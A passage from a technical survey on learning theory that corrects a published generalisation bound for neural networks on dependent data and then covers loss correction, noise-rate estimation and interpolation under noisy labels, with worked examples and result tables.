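Symmetrisation, which we used earlier to bound Δ, introduces one random sign per example by swapping individual examples with their counterparts in a ghost sample. This requires independent data. In the copying sequence, a swap would put a different record in the middle of a run of identical ones, a pattern the process never produces.

Liu and colleagues use one random sign per example before they apply any mixing condition. If that step were valid, it would also cover a sequence that repeats a single draw n times. For that sequence, Δ does not shrink as n grows, because the sample contains only one distinct example, but the average of the random signs shrinks like 1/√n.

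The remedy is to swap whole blocks. *(β, ϖ)-stability for cross-validation and the choice of the number of folds* (2017) traces this independent-blocks technique to Bernstein (1927) and Yu (1994), and *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) applies it to learning from β-mixing data.

1. Cut the sequence into 2μ blocks of length a, so that n = 2aμ. The average loss is half the average over the odd blocks plus half the average over the even blocks, so it is enough to bound the gap for the odd ones. A stretch of a examples separates each odd block from the next.

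2. Replace the odd blocks with μ independent blocks, each with the same internal distribution as before. If the loss never exceeds M, Yu's lemma implies that this changes the expected gap by at most a constant times Mμβ_a.

3. Introduce a ghost set of independent blocks and swap entire blocks. This yields one random sign per block, multiplied by the average loss within the block.

4. Consider only the first example of every block, then only the second, and so on. Each of these a selections contains μ independent examples, so the ordinary bound for norm-bounded networks applies and gives a term of order B/√μ. The block averages are averages over the a selections, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, so the same bound holds for them.

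Since μ = n/(2a), the result is, up to constants and factors that depend on K, λ, D and d,

E[Δ] ≲ B√(a/n) + M(n/a)β_a.

*Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* describes a bound by Mohri and Rostamizadeh as having the same two parts, a standard bound applied to the blocks and the error from treating the blocks as independent. It calls the second part an "approximation error", but this error is unrelated to the function class or the label noise.

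Longer blocks reduce the dependence between blocks but leave fewer of them. For a million records from the copying sequence, the second term is about 0.13M with blocks of 100 and about 0.000002M with blocks of 200, which still leave 2,500 odd-numbered blocks. High-probability guarantees involve the same tradeoff. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) requires a failure probability above 4(μ − 1)β_a, which is 0.53 for blocks of 100 and 0.000007 for blocks of 200.

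The block method gives a conservative bound here. The average of any fixed function over the copying sequence fluctuates as much as it would over n/19, or about 53,000, independent records, but the bound is computed as if there were only 2,500.

When β_a decays exponentially, blocks of length proportional to log n suffice, and the dependence worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor. If β_a decays like a^(−c), balancing the two terms for fixed B and M gives the rate n^(−c/(2c+3)), which is n^(−1/5) for c = 1. *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) finds the same pattern with sharper methods. Deep networks reach the benchmark rate for independent data, up to a logarithmic factor, when mixing is exponential, and slower rates when it is polynomial.

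### The published statistical term

The theorem has B/√(na) where the derivation above gives B√(a/n), so the two differ by a factor of a. The discrepancy arises in the last step of the block argument. For block j, Liu and colleagues form the sum of a scores, each multiplied by its own random sign, and call it y_j. They bound the average of the y_j/a over the μ blocks by

B/(a√μ) = B/√(na),

which treats y_j as if it were the score of one example.

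If each score has its own sign, the sum of the a scores in a block is typically √a times as large as one score. Including that factor gives a bound of B/√(aμ) = B/√n, which is the correct order for independent data. With dependent data, all the scores in a block must share a sign, so their sum can be a times as large as one score. The bound then becomes B/√μ, which is of order B√(a/n).

Both terms in the published bound shrink as a grows, so the best choice would always be one block containing the whole sample, however strong the dependence. For independent data, where β_a = 0, this would give a statistical error of order B/n.

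A single network is a counterexample to the published bound with a = n. Suppose there are two classes, and a network of norm 1 gives them the scores 1 and 0 for every input. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.31 when the recorded label is the first class and 1.31 when it is the second. If the labels are fair coin tosses, its average loss over a million independent examples differs from the expected loss by 0.0004 on average. For networks with one feature, one hidden layer and B = 1, the bound limits the largest gap over the whole class to 0.00003.

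Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*, show more generally how large the Rademacher complexity of such a class is. For ReLU networks of width at least 2 whose last layer has no bias, it lies between B/(2√2·√n) and

B√(2(D + 2 + log(d + 1)))/√n

if the features lie in [−1,1]^d. The upper limit comes from *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017), which bounds complexity by the norms of the weights instead of their number. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, extend an upper limit of the same order to any activation function with slope at most 1. Their lower limit is again of order 1/√n for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. For smooth activations they prove only a lower limit of order 1/n, but the argument from a single fixed network applies to those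 as well.

Two further corrections do not affect the rate for independent data. Replacing dependent blocks with independent ones adds an error proportional to the largest possible loss M, which grows with B for cross-entropy, and the theorem omits this factor. The theorem also reduces K outputs to one by picking the output that differs most between two networks, which introduces a factor of √K. That output can change from one example to the next, so the contraction principle does not apply directly. The standard version of the principle for several outputs gives a factor of order K.

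### The class error

The remaining term, B^(−τ/(d+1)), bounds the distance from κ₀ to the best network in F. It comes from approximating κ₀ by a piecewise polynomial.

We divide the cube into N^d cells of width 1/N and, within each cell, replace κ₀ with its Taylor polynomial of degree r, where r is the largest integer below τ. The error is of order N^(−τ). For τ = 2 the polynomial is linear, and halving the width of the cells divides the error by four. To join the pieces, we multiply each polynomial by a bump function that is positive only near its own cell, with the bumps chosen to add up to 1 everywhere.

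Now count the norm that this construction uses. A bump that rises and falls within a distance of 1/N has a slope of about N, so a network that computes it needs a norm of about N. The sum of several networks needs the sum of their norms, and there are about N^d cells. The total is N^(d+1). Setting this equal to B gives N = B^(1/(d+1)), so the error is of order

N^(−τ) = B^(−τ/(d+1)).

The count assumes that multiplication adds little to the network's norm. A ReLU network can only approximate a product. Liu and colleagues use a multiplication network whose error falls by a factor of 4 with each increase of a parameter k, while the bound on its norm rises by a factor of 2(d + r). To bring the error down to N^(−τ), k has to grow with log N, so this bound grows as a power of N. Their proof drops this factor. Including it would lower the exponent for d = 10 and τ = 2 from 2/11 to about 2/15.5.

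The rate still holds, as Jiao, Wang and Yang prove for sufficiently deep ReLU networks whose width grows with B. They bound the largest error over the cube. Liu and colleagues use the average squared error over the cube, which controls the expected loss only if the feature density is nowhere much higher than the uniform density.

Jiao, Wang and Yang also prove that for d > 2τ, the worst-case error is at least of order (B√D)^(−2τ/(d−2τ)), whatever the width. This is because networks that could closely approximate every smooth function could also fit random signs, and their Rademacher complexity limits how well they can do that. With d = 10 and τ = 2, the guaranteed error is B^(−2/11) and the lower bound is B^(−2/3) for fixed depth, so the best achievable exponent lies between these values.

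### Balancing the two errors

For independent data, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the corrected bound is B/√n + B^(−τ/(d+1)). A larger B raises the first term and lowers the second. They are equal when B = n^((d+1)/(2(τ+d+1))), and both are then

n^(−τ/(2(τ+d+1))).

With ten features and τ = 2, the rate is n^(−1/13), so halving the bound takes about 8,200 (2¹³) times as many examples. With a million examples, n^(−1/13) is still about 0.35, ignoring constants.

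The exponent is small because the number of cells grows as N^d. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider data that lie on a manifold, a p-dimensional curved surface within the d-dimensional cube. For example, photographs of one object from different angles have many pixels but only a few degrees of freedom. Near any point, p coordinates describe the position on the surface, and κ₀ restricted to the surface is a smooth function of them. The patchwork then needs about N^p cells. With p = 3 in place of d = 10, the rate improves to n^(−1/6), and halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples.

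This improvement assumes that the network can compute those p coordinates with only a modest increase in norm. A single linear map for the whole surface is simpler, but it generally needs up to 2p + 1 coordinates to keep distinct points apart. For p = 3, that is seven coordinates, which gives a rate of n^(−1/10).

### From the noisy loss to correct labels

The bound does not include the noise rate or the transition matrix E(x), because it limits the difference in noisy loss between f̂ and f₀. As noted earlier, such a bound does not by itself limit the clean excess risk, and it leaves out the noise bias.

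Liu and colleagues remark that the difference in noisy loss is in general no larger, in absolute value, than the difference in clean loss. The earlier example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.66 contradicts this, because its noisy difference is 0.21 and its clean difference is 0.16. Even if the remark were true, it would bound the noisy difference by the clean one, and the user of a classifier needs the reverse.

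A corollary does bound the clean excess loss, assuming that training on the noisy sample returns exactly the same network as training on the same sample with correct labels. This assumption is much stronger than noise tolerance as defined by Manwani and Sastry or by Ghosh and colleagues, which concerns expected risks. The mean absolute error tolerates symmetric noise in their sense but does not meet the assumption. For example, if six of ten records at some x belong to class 1 and the labels of two of those six flip, the majority label in the sample changes, and so does the best prediction at x.

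A better repair is to compare f̂ with f̃₀, the function with the lowest expected loss on recorded labels. The same four brackets give

0 ≤ L̃(f̂) − L̃(f̃₀) ≤ 2Δ + λ · (distance from κ̃₀ to F),

where κ̃₀ is the score function of f̃₀. This requires κ̃₀ to be smooth. Under class-conditional noise, the noisy class probabilities are fixed weighted averages of the clean ones, so they inherit the smoothness. If the flip rates vary with x, abrupt changes in them can make κ̃₀ much rougher than κ₀.

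For cross-entropy, the new comparator also improves the rate. The loss is flat near its minimum, so an error of size δ in the scores increases the loss by only about δ². Around f₀, which does not minimise the noisy loss, the increase can be of order δ. With the class error squared, balancing it against the estimation error gives a rate of n^(−τ/(2τ+d+1)), or n^(−2/15) for d = 10 and τ = 2.

With two classes, the earlier square-root bound for the logistic loss turns this into a noisy 0-1 excess risk of order n^(−1/15). The noisy excess risk then converts to clean excess risk in the same way as for any other learner.

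### Optimal rates for deep classifiers

Recent work on correctly labelled data shows how much faster deep networks can learn. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, study two classes with a posterior of smoothness τ that satisfies Tsybakov's margin condition with exponent α. The best possible worst-case rate for the 0-1 excess risk is

n^(−(α+1)τ/(d+(α+2)τ)),

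and ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss reach it up to logarithms. For α = 0, their earlier bound for networks trained with the logistic loss has the exponent 1/12 when d = 10 and τ = 2, compared with the optimal 1/7. They conclude that logistic training may be suboptimal.

They also allow the posterior to be a composition of simpler functions, each of which depends on only d* variables or takes a maximum. If τ ≥ 1, d* replaces d in the formula. This affects the rate much as the manifold assumption does, but the features may fill the whole cube.

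*A general framework for deep learning* (2025) covers the logistic loss with a bounded score function of smoothness τ, an assumption close to that of Liu and colleagues. It obtains a rate of n^(−2τ/(2τ+d)) for the excess logistic risk, both for independent data and for several kinds of mixing sequences, and this rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) also obtains the optimal rate, up to a factor of log³ n, for logistic classification of Markov data when the score function is a composition of simpler functions.

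The table compares the powers of 1/n for τ = 2, ignoring logarithms.

| Bound | Quantity bounded | 10 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, corrected | Noisy loss relative to f₀ | 1/13 | 1/6 |
| The same with f̃₀ as comparator | Excess cross-entropy on noisy labels | 2/15 | 1/4 |
| *A general framework for deep learning* | Excess logistic risk | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, α = 0 | 0-1 excess risk | 1/7 | 2/7 |
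| Zhang and colleagues, α = 1 | 0-1 excess risk | 1/4 | 4/9 |

The third and fourth rows are consistent because the square-root conversion from logistic to 0-1 risk halves the exponent. With ten features, halving the excess logistic risk takes about 11 times as many examples at the optimal rate, compared with about 180 times as many at the rate in the second row.

If the posterior itself is smooth but may reach 0 or 1, the log-odds are unbounded and learning is slower. For this case, Zhang and colleagues report an optimal exponent of τ/(τ + d) for the logistic risk, which is 1/6 for ten features and τ = 2. They also quote a result for K classes with the same exponent and a factor of K^((τ+3d)/(τ+d)), which is about 460 for ten classes and the same τ and d.

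Much of the gap between the corrected bound and the optimal rates comes from Δ, which covers the whole class, whereas the proofs of faster rates cover only networks close to the optimum, as the earlier margin-based bounds do. Jiao, Wang and Yang point out a different advantage of the norm-based approach, which is that its approximation bounds depend only on the norm constraint. They can therefore be combined with norm-based complexity bounds for networks with more weights than training examples.

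The optimal rates also apply to noisy labels if we treat the recorded labels as the population to be learned. Symmetric noise doesn't change the posterior's smoothness or its Tsybakov exponent, so the clean excess risk scales with the same power of n as it does with correct labels. Under class-conditional noise with unequal rates, the margin condition must hold where the noisy posterior crosses 1/2, and the noise bias remains no matter how fast the estimation error shrinks.

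## Correcting the loss for known or estimated noise rates

Noise-ignorant learning keeps its noise bias because the classifier with the lowest noisy risk may not have the lowest clean risk. A learner who knows the flip rates can remove this bias by minimising a modified loss whose average over the recorded labels equals the clean risk. The modified loss varies more from record to record, however, which weakens the guarantees on sampling error. The noise-tolerant losses described earlier don't require the flip rates, but they don't generally remove the bias caused by unequal rates.

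### The corrected loss

Suppose the noise is class-conditional and fix a prediction. Let ℓ(1) be its loss if the true label is 1 and ℓ(0) its loss if the true label is 0. Natarajan and colleagues look for two replacement values, c(1) for a recorded 1 and c(0) for a recorded 0, that average to the right loss whatever the true label is:

(1 − ρ₁)c(1) + ρ₁c(0) = ℓ(1)

ρ₀c(1) + (1 − ρ₀)c(0) = ℓ(0).

If ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1, these equations have exactly one solution:

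c(1) = [(1 − ρ₀)ℓ(1) − ρ₁ℓ(0)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

c(0) = [(1 − ρ₁)ℓ(0) − ρ₀ℓ(1)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

In the running example, ρ₁ = 0.4 and ρ₀ = 0.1, so c(1) = 1.8ℓ(1) − 0.8ℓ(0) and c(0) = 1.2ℓ(0) − 0.2ℓ(1). The table gives the values for the 0-1 loss and a check of the averages.

| Prediction | Loss if 1 is recorded | Loss if 0 is recorded | Average for a true 1 | Average for a true 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
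| 1 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0 | 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1 |
| 0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 1 | 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0 |

The corrected loss is negative when a prediction agrees with the recorded label, and it is more negative when that label is 1. This makes sense because 86% of the recorded 1s are true 1s, whereas 69% of the recorded 0s are true 0s.

The expected corrected loss equals R(f) for every classifier f. As the sample grows, ERM with this loss therefore converges to f_F, the classifier in F with the lowest clean risk. The excess risk consists only of estimation error and the usual approximation error of F.

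### The price in sampling error

The 0-1 loss takes values between 0 and 1, but the corrected loss ranges from −0.8 to 1.8, an interval 2.6 times as wide. The gap in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to this width, so the same guarantee takes 2.6² ≈ 6.8 times as many records. In general the width is

(1 + |ρ₁ − ρ₀|) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

Natarajan and colleagues obtain the same factor for surrogate losses. The correction can raise the constant L in the contraction principle by up to this factor, so the factor also appears in the bound on the Rademacher complexity. Their theorem omits it from the term for the failure probability, which also needs it because that term depends on the range of the loss. For the cutoff rules and 1,000 records, the bound on the expected excess risk rises from 0.05 with correct labels to 0.13.

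The actual error is much smaller. Under the large-sample approximation used earlier, ERM with the corrected loss has an average excess risk of about 0.62 n^(−2/3), compared with 0.26 n^(−2/3) for correct labels. For 1,000 records, these are 0.006 and 0.003. Noise-ignorant ERM has a noise bias of 0.09 and a sampling error of about 0.007. So the correction adds no sampling error here, measured in clean risk, beyond what the noise itself causes.

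The correction can do more harm when the loss is unbounded. With the logistic loss and a score s, the corrected loss for a recorded 1 is log(1 + e^(−s)) − 0.8s, which falls without limit as s grows. For a recorded 0, it falls without limit as s becomes more negative. A network that can memorise every recorded label can therefore push its training loss towards minus infinity. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) examines this link between negative empirical risk and overfitting, and describes how researchers fixed the problem in learning from positive and unlabelled examples by using an estimator that cannot go negative.

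The corrected loss can also be hard to minimise. The logistic loss stays convex because the correction only adds a term proportional to s, but the hinge loss becomes non-convex. Natarajan and colleagues note that the average corrected hinge loss is still close to the clean hinge risk, which is convex. They propose minimising the largest convex function that lies below this average, but say that this function is generally difficult to compute in many dimensions.

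### Moving the threshold

Predicting 0 instead of 1 raises the corrected 0-1 loss by 2.6 if the recorded label is 1 and lowers it by 1.4 if the recorded label is 0. Only these differences affect which classifier ERM chooses, so correcting the 0-1 loss is the same as weighting errors on recorded 1s by 2.6 and errors on recorded 0s by 1.4. At a given x, predicting 1 is better when 2.6η̃(x) ≥ 1.4(1 − η̃(x)), or η̃(x) ≥ 0.35. The robust nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier uses the same threshold, ½(1 + ρ₀ − ρ₁), to restore the correct cutoff. A learner who already has a good estimate of η̃ can use this threshold without retraining.

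*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to problems where one kind of error is worse than the other. If the best threshold on the clean posterior is t, the threshold on the noisy one is ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)t. If a missed case is again four times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.2. The noisy threshold in the running example is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is also 0.2, so a learner who ignored the noise would happen to use the right threshold.

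For surrogate losses, weighting and correcting are different methods. Under symmetric noise the two weights are equal, so weighting changes nothing. On the three-point population described earlier, with 20% of labels flipped, the classifier trained with the weighted logistic loss still gets half of the clean labels wrong. The corrected logistic loss has the same average as the logistic loss on clean labels, so training on it with unlimited data leads to a perfect separator.

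Natarajan and colleagues compared the corrected logistic loss with a class-weighted support vector machine on six standard data sets. With 30% of positives and 10% of negatives flipped, the corrected loss was more accurate on four of them, most clearly on heart disease data (84% against 57%), and the support vector machine was more accurate on the other two. With 40% of both classes flipped, the corrected loss was less accurate than always predicting the larger class on two data sets and at most two percentage points more accurate on two others. The data sets have between 215 and about 2,100 examples, and at 40% noise each label is worth about a twenty-fifth of a correct one.

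They chose the flip rates by cross-validation on noisy labels instead of giving the methods the true rates. This can undo the correction because accuracy on the recorded labels is highest for f̃*. In the running example, cross-validation would favour rates that put the cutoff at 0.8.

### Many classes

With K classes, collect the losses of a prediction under each possible true label in a vector ℓ. The corrected losses, one for each recorded label, are

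c = E⁻¹ℓ,

where E is the transition matrix. Averaging over the labels recorded for true class i multiplies c by row i of E, which returns the i-th entry of ℓ. Patrini and colleagues, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), call this backward correction, because it goes one step back through the noise process.

For the earlier object with posterior (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), where 30% of true 1s are labeled 2, inverting E changes only the loss for a recorded 1, which becomes 1.43ℓ(1) − 0.43ℓ(2). The noisy posterior is (0.28, 0.47, 0.25), so the expected corrected 0-1 loss is 0.28 × (−0.43) + 0.47 + 0.25 = 0.60 for predicting class 1 and 0.28 × 1.43 + 0.25 = 0.65 for predicting class 2. These equal the clean error probabilities, so class 1 is again the better prediction.

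If E is close to singular, its inverse has large entries. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the corrected 0-1 loss is −7.2 when the prediction matches the recorded label and 1.8 when it does not. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing E with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise than there is. In the running example, an equal mixture gives flip rates of 0.2 and 0.05. This reduces the width of the loss from 2.6 to about 1.5, but it also moves the cutoff to 0.65, which leaves a bias of about 0.02.

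### Wrong rates

Using the wrong noise rates produces a bias that more noisy data does not remove. The table shows the effect of using the wrong flip rate for true 1s when ρ₀ is correctly set to 0.1.

| Assumed flip rate of true 1s | Threshold on η̃ | Cutoff | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 (true rate) | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |
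| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The first row is the same as ignoring the noise. A rough estimate of the noise rates removes most of the bias, because the excess risk grows with the square of the error in the cutoff.

The threshold depends only on the difference between the rates, so errors of the same size and direction in both cancel out. Natarajan and colleagues tested wrong rates on the six data sets by applying symmetric noise and shifting both assumed rates by up to 0.4. Accuracy mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the true rates. This test is easy to pass if both rates shift by the same amount in the same direction, because the threshold then stays at 1/2.

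### Estimating the rates from noisy labels alone

Noisy labels alone do not determine the flip rates, because a correctly labelled population could have produced the same data. The usual remedy, used in the robust nearest-neighbour classifier, is to assume that the clean posterior comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, and to calculate the rates from the lowest and highest values of η̃. In the running example, η̃ ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, which gives the correct rates, and the corrected threshold is the midpoint, 0.35.

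With 1,000 records, one could estimate the two ends from the recorded 1s among the 100 lowest and the 100 highest scores. The expected shares are 0.125 and 0.575, each slightly too far inside the range, but the midpoint is still 0.35. Chance errors in the two shares add about 0.0035 to the average excess risk, far less than the 0.09 that they help to remove. (This shortcut relies on knowing that the posterior rises with the score.)

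In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Scott, Blanchard and Handy state the condition in terms of the classes. The features of the recorded 0s and of the recorded 1s each follow a mixture of the distributions for true 0s and true 1s. They argue that the noisy data determine the mixing proportions exactly when the true classes are mutually irreducible, meaning that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing the other's. *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) puts this more simply as having at least one unambiguous positive case and one unambiguous negative case.

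Under this condition, subtraction recovers the densities of the true classes. We subtract a multiple of the density of the recorded 1s from the density of the recorded 0s, using the largest multiple that keeps the difference nonnegative everywhere. In the running example that multiple is 0.36, and the difference reaches zero at a score of 1. Rescaled to integrate to 1, the difference is 2(1 − x), the density of the true 0s.

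Irreducibility can hold even when no object has a perfectly certain label. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) shows that it holds for two normal distributions with different means and equal variances, because the true label becomes almost certain far out in the tails. The condition fails if the variances differ. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the means are one unit apart and the classes are equally common, the posterior of the narrower class never exceeds about 0.70. A learner who relied on irreducibility would then conclude from perfectly correct labels that about 30% of that class's labels had been flipped.

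This error is always an overestimate of the noise. According to *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016), the condition amounts to choosing, among all explanations of the data, the one that makes the two classes as different as possible. The estimate is therefore the largest amount of noise that the data allow. In the correctly labelled population with posterior 0.1 + 0.5x, using this estimate would move the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5 and create an excess risk of 0.045. For more than two classes, *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) generalises the condition to joint irreducibility.

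Even if the data determine the noise rates, learning them may take arbitrarily many samples, because unambiguous cases may be arbitrarily rare. In *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, Reeve and Kabán recall a proof that the existence of such cases alone guarantees no rate of convergence. Some work assumes whole regions in which the true label is certain, which gives an error of order 1/√n. Reeve and Kabán instead assume a smooth posterior.

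### Rates that depend on the features

The correction formula also works when the flip rates vary with x, provided one inserts the rates for each object. Menon and colleagues show this for two classes, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes it for a matrix E(x). But with two classes, the learner now needs two unknown functions instead of two numbers.

The minimax lower bound of Zhu and colleagues, under which some error remains at any sample size, does not rule out consistent correction under class-conditional noise. Its proof relies on a feature value where the recorded label gives no information about the true one. If the same two noise rates applied at every feature value, they could be determined from the rest of the population.

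A class-conditional correction can do harm when the noise is not class-conditional. In the earlier example, 45% of labels flip at scores above 0.5 and none flip below. The noise bias is zero, so ignoring the noise is safe. The noisy posterior rises from 0 to 0.5, and then slowly to 0.55. A learner who assumed constant rates within each class would estimate ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 0.45, and set the threshold on the noisy posterior at 0.275. The score cutoff would also fall to 0.275, giving an excess risk of about 0.05.

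### Adding a small clean sample

Flip rates can be estimated from hand-checked records instead of from assumptions about the posterior. Suppose an expert audits m records from the running example, about half of them true 1s, and the learner estimates each class's flip rate as the share of its audited labels that were flipped. The resulting threshold errors add about 0.66/m to the average excess risk. With 100 audited and 10,000 noisy records, the total excess risk is about 0.008. Using the 100 correct labels alone gives about 0.012, and using the noisy records alone gives more than 0.09.

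Such an audit measures only the average rate in each class. If 45% of labels flip where the probability of a true 1 is above 0.5 and none flip below that, the audit would show that 34% of true 1s and 11% of true 0s flip. The correction would then put the cutoff at about 0.39 and create a bias of about 0.013.

The method in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* can also use the audited records to estimate rates that vary with x. It has three steps.

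1. Estimate η̃ from the large noisy sample and the flip rates from the audited sample, where both the true and the recorded labels are known.

2. Compare the estimate of η̃(x) for each noisy record with the corrected threshold. If the two differ by more than a safety margin τ, replace the recorded label with the label that f* would give.

3. Deal separately with the remaining records, which lie near the boundary. Either an expert labels them, or the learner draws a random label for each according to its estimated clean posterior and redraws it in every pass through the data. Then train a classifier on all the records.

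In the running example with τ = 0.05 and exact estimates, records with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 go to the expert. If the learner estimates the flip rate of true 1s as 0.3, this range shifts to 0.5 to 0.7. All the automatic labels are still correct, because the margin is just wide enough to make up for this error.

The theory assumes that the flip rates at each x add up to less than 1, that Tsybakov's margin condition holds, and that the posteriors, the flip rates and the decision boundary are smooth. The margin τ must exceed the estimation error everywhere in the feature space. Audited records may have a different feature distribution from the noisy ones, but they must cover the same range of features and have the same label probabilities at each x.

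With expert labels near the boundary, the bound on the excess risk shrinks at the same rate as for n correct labels. For ten features, a boundary of smoothness 2 and a margin exponent of 1, that rate is n^(−1/6). Random labels add a term for the estimation errors. Under class-conditional noise, estimating the two flip rates from n₀ audited records contributes 1/n₀ to this term, and estimating the noisy posterior contributes a part of order n^(−2/33) if the posterior has smoothness 2 and an intrinsic complexity of 2. Under instance-dependent noise, the extra term is of order n₀^(−2/33), so halving it would take about 90,000 times as many audited records.

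The rate for expert labels also depends on the size of the audited sample, n₀. The share of records near the boundary goes to zero only if n₀ grows along with n. If n₀ is fixed, the number of records the expert must label grows in proportion to n.

The simulations used 5,000 noisy records and 500 runs per setting. The table gives the average excess risk for one problem with ten features and another with a hundred.

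| Training data | Class-conditional noise, 500 audited | Instance-dependent noise, 1,000 audited | Instance-dependent noise, 2,000 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited records only | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.030 |
| Noisy records only | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Both, random labels near the boundary | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Both, expert labels for 10% of noisy records | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| Both, expert labels for all boundary records | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
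| 5,000 correct labels | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Under class-conditional noise, 500 audited records are enough to come close to the result for correct labels. Under instance-dependent noise, random labels barely improve on the better of the two simple baselines, as the slow rate in n₀ would suggest. A robust training method that uses only noisy labels did better, at 0.059, than random labels with 1,000 audited records. The expert-label rows use 500 more clean labels than the table's column headings show, because the expert also labels 10% of the noisy records. In the class-conditional problem, results came close to those for correct labels once τ reached 0.25. At that margin, with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, every record with a clean posterior between about 8% and 92% goes to the expert.

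Another test of the method used 26,684 chest X-rays. Software had extracted their pneumonia labels from medical records, and radiologists later checked the labels. About 12.6% of the extracted labels were wrong. In each run, 70% of the images served as the noisy sample, 10% as the audited sample and 20% as the test set. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, and F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right.

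| Training data | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited images only | 82.5% | 0.815 | 0.504 |
| Noisy images only | 81.5% | 0.863 | 0.373 |
| Both, random labels near the boundary | 82.9% | 0.860 | 0.565 |
| Both, expert labels for all boundary images | 83.4% | 0.867 | 0.572 |
| Correct labels for all training images | 83.5% | 0.870 | 0.574 |

The classifier trained on noisy labels ranks the images almost as well as the one trained on correct labels, but its F1 is much lower. We would expect this if the noise mainly shifts the threshold, as class-conditional noise does. Random labels near the boundary raise F1 from 0.373 to 0.565 while AUC falls slightly, so most of the gain probably comes from a better cutoff. The comparison leaves out the simplest use of the audited images, which is to move the threshold of the classifier trained on noisy labels.

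## Memorised labels and measured excess risk

The bounds on sampling error are useful when the function class is too small to reproduce arbitrary labels. Many learners, including large neural networks, reach zero training error on noisy data, so they reproduce the wrong labels too. Their estimation error can stay large at any sample size and is easy to mistake for noise bias in an experiment.

### Copying the nearest label

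The one-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the recorded label of the training example closest to x. Suppose the features determine the true label and each recorded label is wrong with probability ρ < 1/2. In a large sample, the nearest example almost always has the same true label as x, so the rule errs when that example's recorded label is wrong. Its clean error therefore tends to ρ.

Symmetric noise leaves the best classifier unchanged, so the noise bias is zero and all of this excess risk is estimation error. At 20% noise, the excess risk stays at 0.2 whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. Voting among three neighbours lowers the limiting error to 0.104, and voting among 25 lowers it to below 0.001, but these votes no longer reproduce every training label.

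The noisy risk gives the same figure. The prediction disagrees with a fresh recorded label when exactly one of the two labels flipped, which has probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). The lowest possible noisy risk is ρ, so the noisy excess risk is ρ(1 − 2ρ). Dividing by 1 − 2ρ gives a clean excess risk of ρ.

In the running example, the rule predicts 1 at score x with probability 0.1 + 0.5x. Its clean risk tends to 0.417, which exceeds the Bayes risk by 0.167. Noise bias accounts for 0.09 of this excess and estimation error for the other 0.077. On correct labels, the rule would still have an excess risk of 0.083, because it also copies the randomness of the true labels.

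### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A classifier that fits every training label is called an interpolator. Mallinar and colleagues named the regimes of overfitting in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022). Overfitting is benign if the interpolator's risk tends to the Bayes risk as the sample grows, catastrophic if it tends to the risk of guessing, and tempered if the limit lies in between, as it does for the one-nearest-neighbour rule.

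Every interpolator has zero training error, so its regime depends on its predictions away from the training points. A classifier that repeats the training labels at the training points and predicts 0 everywhere else overfits catastrophically when the classes are equally common. If it instead takes a majority vote among many neighbours at new points, it overfits benignly. Both classifiers minimise the empirical risk over the class of all functions, so ERM alone does not determine the regime.

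The regimes are defined relative to the distribution that produced the training labels. With noisy labels, benign overfitting therefore means that the noisy excess risk vanishes, but the noise bias remains.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five interpolators on a simulated task. One feature with eight values determines the true label, 16 binary features are irrelevant, and 15% of the labels are wrong. The table shows excess risk measured on noisy labels, with 4,096 training examples.

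| Learner | Variation of predictions (bits) | Noisy excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

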